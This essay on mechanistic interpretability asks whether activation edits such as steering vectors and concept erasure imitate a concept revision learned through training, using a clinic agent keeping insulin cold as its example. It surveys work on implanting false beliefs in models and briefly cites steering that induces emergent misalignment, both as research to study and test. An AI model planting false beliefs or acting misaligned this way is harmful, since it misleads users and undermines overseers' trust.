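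and the total is $\epsilon L_{\text{CL}}+L_{\text{DAS}}$, where $L_{\text{DAS}}$ rewards the right output and $\epsilon$ sets the balance. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, a version that applied only to the relevant directions lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% both ways, and its directions transferred better to classes they had not seen. Because the target is an average, the method has the same weakness as projection. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways.

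Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in the later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2 Small, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on pathways visible in single neurons from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helps when the model has a real mechanism for the search to find, but when they barred DAS from the model's genuine signal, 92–100% of the remaining successes still ran through the planted units.

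Small edits are the simplest remedy, and they reduce some risks. After Rivera and Africa's training, Gemma 2 9B almost never reported injections below strength 1 but reported over 90% of those at strength 2. Overshooting is also risky. Before planting any pathways, Liu and Chen used DAS to learn directions, which they applied at up to four times normal strength. In the three larger models, 31–63% of the successes this produced on the gender task relied mainly on pathways visible in single neurons. But Liu and Chen's result on distance shows that a small, typical-looking edit can still work through a hidden pathway. A small edit may also leave too much of the old concept in place to count as a revision.

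A swap can be checked more directly than a new split, because the replacement concept already has natural examples. After replacing insulin with saline, the researcher can compare activity in the later layers with that in unedited runs about saline, and clamp any values outside the range seen in those runs. If the agent's choice stays the same after clamping, the edit probably worked through computations the model already uses for saline, unless it relied on an unusual combination of ordinary values. A new split has no natural runs to compare with, so unusual activity in the later layers could come from a hidden pathway or from the new distinction itself.

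## Whether an imposed edit resembles a revision made by learning

An edit can keep every activation within its natural range and still imitate learning poorly. Chemists gave up phlogiston because experiments contradicted it, and the change altered much of the rest of their chemistry. An edit changes a model without any such evidence. Anyone who uses edits to study how a change in concepts would affect an agent's goals has to consider whether this difference invalidates the result.

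### The argument from artificiality

The case against the analogy has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A learned revision responds to evidence, while an edit takes hold whatever the evidence is.
2. A learned revision spreads to connected beliefs, while an edit changes one concept and leaves the others alone.
3. A learned revision supplies a successor to the old concept, while an edit may only leave a gap.
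4. A learned revision changes the weights, so later layers come to treat the concept differently. An activation edit leaves them as they were.
5. So the way a goal fares under an edit does not show how it would fare under learning.

The conclusion also assumes that these differences affect what happens to the goal. A model aeroplane in a wind tunnel differs from a real one in many ways, but engineers still use it to predict lift because they have checked such predictions against real flights.

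*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, an essay on the machine-learning conference blog ICLR Blogposts, argues that a network keeps no separate record of a fact. It "knows" that Rome is the capital of Italy because it reliably turns the right inputs into "Rome". The essay separates edits to single facts, edits to whole relations (such as the one between countries and capitals), changes in how a model organises its concepts, and changes to its character. Concept revision is a change in how a model organises its concepts, which the essay says is often a side effect of broad training. The essay advises editors to "Edit the belief, not the overall worldview." That is sensible for somebody correcting a model's facts, but an experimenter who wants to imitate concept revision needs some of the worldview to change, so an edit that is good by the essay's standard would be a bad imitation. The essay argues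 from analogies, not experiments, so its premises still need testing.

### Whether the change responds to evidence

A researcher who adds a vector to a model's activations adds it whatever the text says. The model goes on responding to the text, though, and the two influences seem to combine in a simple way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various things that fit a persona, such as a narcissist's. They put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, and also added a steering vector for the persona at different strengths. If $o$ is the odds that the model follows the persona, their account is

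$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the vector, $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ reflects how readily the model follows the persona at the start, and the team fitted all four constants to the model's answers. Predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98.

With invented constants $a=2$, $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the model needs 36 examples to have a 50% chance of following the persona, since $\sqrt{36}=6$. Adding the vector at strength 1 reduces the number of examples needed to 16, and subtracting the vector increases it to 64.

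Bigelow and colleagues conclude that examples act as evidence, while steering changes how plausible the model found the persona before it saw any examples. This supports the premise, because the edit gives the model a conclusion without the reasons for it. But evidence still affects the edited model. An agent with an edited insulin concept might drift back to its old classification after reading the patient's notes, while an agent that had learned the revision from those notes would find nothing in them to contradict it. A researcher can reduce this mismatch by including the evidence for the revision in the prompt. The formula may not carry over to concept revision, because Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested choices between two answers and found a small model on which steering had no clear effect.

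### How far a change spreads

Some edits spread further than the argument implies. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China inside a model, the capital, language, continent and currency all changed. Edits can also be shallow. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested whether an implanted fact affected answers to related questions, survived challenges and resembled genuine knowledge when measured with a probe. Prompting and targeted changes to the weights mostly failed. Training on synthetic documents that treat the fact as true often succeeded, but facts that contradicted basic world knowledge stayed brittle.

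There is therefore more than one kind of learning to compare edits with. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B false facts in three ways. They put the fact in the prompt, trained a separate copy of the model for each fact on 10,000 documents about it, or trained one copy on documents about many facts. In the third method, each document followed the fact it was about, so that the model would learn to treat any fact in that position as true. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

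On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The model trained on many facts was tested on facts it had not trained on, and succeeded 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. It came close to the separately trained copies on some multi-step reasoning questions, but gave way more easily when a user pushed back. The researchers also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the activations. These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact, and mostly disappeared when a model had learned to accept it.

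Natural changes can also affect what a model says and what it does by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral and safety questions with each other. Afterward, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% and its choice of action in 40.0%. So when a swapped model answers in the new terms but keeps its old routines, the mismatch is not in itself a sign that the change was artificial.

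### Where the successor comes from

Erasing a concept puts nothing in its place, and patching can supply a replacement only if the model already represents it. But text in a prompt can lead a model to represent concepts in a new way. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) gave models sequences of familiar words generated by random walks on a grid. Once the sequence was long enough, the activations for the words suddenly rearranged to match the grid.

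A rule stated in the prompt can also rearrange a model's representations. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order of the days of the week was a scrambled one, then measured how well the distances between the days' activations matched each order. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, the match at the end of the prompt was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the usual one, where 1 is perfect. When the rule instead described a family tree of days, the activations for the same seven days were arranged by depth in the tree. The effect also appeared with meaningless tokens, for which the model had no earlier arrangement to reuse, so swapping two stored concepts could not have produced it.

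David and Fomin also tested whether the models used the new arrangement. When they replaced one day's activation with another's, the larger models answered with the day that followed the replacement in the scrambled order. Smaller models were much worse at this, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept to the usual order of the week. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models often encode a new meaning from the context but fail to use it, and that even the strongest closed models tested were unreliable. Learning, like an imposed edit, can therefore leave a model with a successor concept that it barely uses.

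### What changing the weights adds

Learning changes a model's weights only during training, because a model that revises a concept while reading a prompt keeps the same weights. Even for training, the difference between changing weights and editing activations is smaller than it looks. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when a change in activations can do the same job as a small change in weights. They found that the best place for the activation change is after a layer has added its output back into the residual stream. Edits trained there came, on average, within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full training, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly found that trained steering vectors improved scores on mathematics tests about as much as full training did for nearly every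 model and dataset.

An imposed edit can match a revision made by learning on some inputs and differ from it on others. Suppose a layer receives $x$, computes $F(x)=\max(0,x)$ and passes on $x+F(x)$. Training might triple the weight on $F$, which gives $x+3F(x)$. An edit that doubles the layer's output gives $2(x+F(x))$. Both turn an input of 1 into 4, but for an input of −1 the trained layer gives −1 and the edited one gives −2. They differ because the edit cannot change $F(x)$ without also changing $x$. In this case, a gate that applied the edit only to positive inputs would remove the difference.

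Some training amounts to adding a constant vector to a model's activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on distances between known cities and one labelled, for example, "City 12345". The trained model could sometimes name the real city and answer questions about it, a small case of learning what a word refers to. When the team trained only one layer, the resulting change to the activations lay along nearly the same line at almost every token. On a related task, inferring a hidden mathematical function, adding such a vector to the original model reproduced part of what the model learned through training.

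But training can also change what a direction does. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained to reason at length, which often reconsiders with words such as "Wait". They found a direction in the original model's activations that made the trained model reconsider more often when they added it, but had no such effect in the original model. Editing only the original model would therefore have missed the direction's role after training. The study covers one model and only part of the mechanism, but it is the clearest support for the premise, since an edit made before further training can test only the uses a concept already has.

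### Whether learning discards the old concept

The evidence suggests that models often keep the old concept alongside the new one, whereas the argument assumes that learning replaces it. In David and Fomin's experiment, the model answered by the scrambled order of days, but its activation at the word for the day still followed the ordinary week. The scrambled order appeared only as the model processed the rest of the sentence.

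Lampinen and colleagues' replayed conversations, in which a model's "truth" direction reversed, support the same conclusion. After a conversation about machine consciousness, the model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its own consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. They also replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The representation of which answers were true switched back and forth with each speaker. A model that had discarded its first view could not have returned to it so easily. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect.

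Training seems to leave old structure in place too. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models that were trained further after a steering edit was written into their weights. The earlier behaviour partly came back, but the edit itself reversed by only 0.4% on average and never by more than 2%, so the behaviour must have returned by other routes. This fits the claim in *A Philosophy of Model Editing* that forgetting in a network is closer to suppression than deletion.

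If learning mostly adds a concept and changes which concept the model uses, LEACE imitates it poorly, because LEACE destroys linear information that a learner would keep. A chemist who rejected phlogiston could still read an old textbook and understand what its author meant. A swap or a gated edit resembles this kind of learning more closely because it leaves the old distinction recoverable.

### The size of imposed and natural changes

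An edit can produce the right behaviour through a change that no text the model reads would cause. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly, though a small mismatch may not matter. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large the mismatch can be.

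One experiment gave two models a language task with ten examples, either correct or shuffled so that the answers no longer matched the questions. It then tested several edits meant to make the models behave on the shuffled prompt as they did on the correct one. One edit added a "function vector", an average of what certain attention heads write on correct prompts. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activation at the last token, at the chosen layer and every later one.

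| What they imposed on the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The correct prompt's activation, at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| The function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At the strength where steering worked, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, several other meaningful directions of the same length worked at least as well. So here a successful edit did not recreate the state that the examples would have produced. The comparison covers one task per model, which the team picked because steering worked well on it.

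The same paper shows an edit that later layers use just as they would use a natural value. The team trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write the state down after each one. Then they changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. This test would suit concept revision well because it measures whether the model can reason from the edited value in new ways.

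The path of an edit matters as well as its length. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving an activation along the circle of weekdays took the output from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Moving it in a straight line between the same points made the output jump between non-adjacent days.

### The case for edits

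Narrow training changes more than the intended concept. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly trained models with their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference in activations revealed the subject of the training, and adding more of that difference made the models write text like their training data. Mixing in other data removed most of the trace but sometimes made the intended content harder to learn. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on each false fact separately also damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a way to reduce this damage by training an earlier checkpoint of the model and grafting the result onto the finished one. The resulting models' rate of belief in made-up entities was 30–46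 percentage points lower than that of models trained in the usual way.

If a trained agent stops looking after the insulin, the cause could be the revised concept, traces of the training text or a weaker ability to tell what is real. An edit with a good control leaves fewer possible causes and can be repeated exactly. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained steering vectors for the same hidden function with different random seeds, the vectors pointed in quite different directions, so learning may not make the same change each time.

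Suppose the clinic agent stops cooling the pen after an edit to its insulin concept, a control edit does no harm, and checks find no sign of a hidden pathway. As with erasure, the behaviour must have depended on the concept or on something else the edit disturbed. A learned revision would therefore cause the same failure if it removed the concept and left the agent no other way to find the pen. Actual learning might avoid this by connecting the agent's instruction to a successor concept. The designers can still use the dependence to identify which connection learning would have to preserve, though de Blanc worried that nothing guarantees it will.

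If the agent still cools the pen after the edit, and the checks for leftover information and self-repair find nothing, then it did not need the concept in those cases. Losing that concept alone should therefore not break the goal, even if learning caused the loss. But the researcher cannot infer that the goal would survive learning as a whole, because a real revision might also change what the agent takes the word "insulin" in its instruction to mean, or give it a new concept that the goal could attach to instead. An edit confined to the items does not test for either change.

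### A calibration experiment

To find out whether edits predict the effects of learning, researchers can teach a model a revised concept, record how its activations change, and impose that change on a copy that never learned the revision. Using an invented drug, here called velorin, as the concept avoids the associations that models already have with insulin.

1. Train a model on documents that describe velorin as a single drug that patients inject before meals and at night and have to keep cold.
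2. Make copies. Teach some of them, by further training with unrelated text mixed in, that laboratories have found velorin to be two substances, one in the mealtime pen and one in the night pen. Teach others by putting a report of the finding in the prompt. Leave one copy untouched.
3. Check that the revision took hold, with questions several steps removed from it and with push-back from a simulated user.
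4. Run the taught and untouched copies on the same storeroom prompts, and subtract their activations at each layer and token: $\delta = h_{\text{taught}}-h_{\text{untouched}}$. Adila and colleagues use the same difference as an ideal target for their edits.
5. On new prompts, add the average of $\delta$ to the untouched copy at its recorded size. Separately, apply an edit that splits the concept by hand.
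6. Sort every run into the same four outcomes as in the clinic test.

The step that records the change needs controls. A trained copy's $\delta$ includes general effects of training, so the researcher should subtract the change in a copy trained on similar documents that report no discovery. For copies taught through the prompt, the comparison should start after the report and use an unrelated report of the same length as the baseline. The researcher should also average $\delta$ across prompts, because adding each prompt's own $\delta$ at every layer and token would turn the untouched copy's activations into the trained copy's, which would test only the code.

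Suppose the instruction is to keep the patient's velorin cold, and the cool box holds two items. "Velorin" refers to both pens, but the old description fits only the mealtime pen. All the numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Untouched copy | Taught copy | Second taught copy | Recorded change imposed | Split by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the referent | 90% | 80% | 76% | 74% | 60% |
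| Follows the old description | 4% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 25% |
| Follows the proxy | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Breaks down | 4% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Distance from the taught copy | 10 | – | 4 | 6 | 20 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns, in percentage points. The second taught copy, which differs from the first only in its random seed, shows how close a good imitation could come. By that standard, the recorded change does well. The split by hand does worse than no edit, so a researcher who had only that result would have greatly overestimated the damage learning does.

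Other researchers have run parts of this experiment, though none seems to have applied it to a revised concept and a goal. Wang, Engels and colleagues' extracted vector is one example. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The researchers began with training on a narrow programming task that is known to make models misbehave in unrelated areas. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations over thousands of prompts and added it to the original. The original then misbehaved in the same unrelated areas, in several of them more often than the trained model, but showed fewer stray traces of the programming task. However, the researchers added the difference at three times its recorded size, so the result does not show what adding it at its recorded size would do.

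If the edited agent fails where the taught ones succeed, the researcher can add parts of the recorded change to the edit until the goal recovers, which would show what the edit lacked and learning had supplied. If the taught agents fail where the edited one succeeds, the failure may come from a new use of the concept in the later layers, as in Ward and colleagues' experiment. The researcher can test this by adding the recorded change to the taught copies a second time. If this makes their choices worse but the same addition does nothing to the untouched copy, training has changed how the model uses the concept, and the researcher could not have predicted the failure by editing only the concept in the untouched copy.
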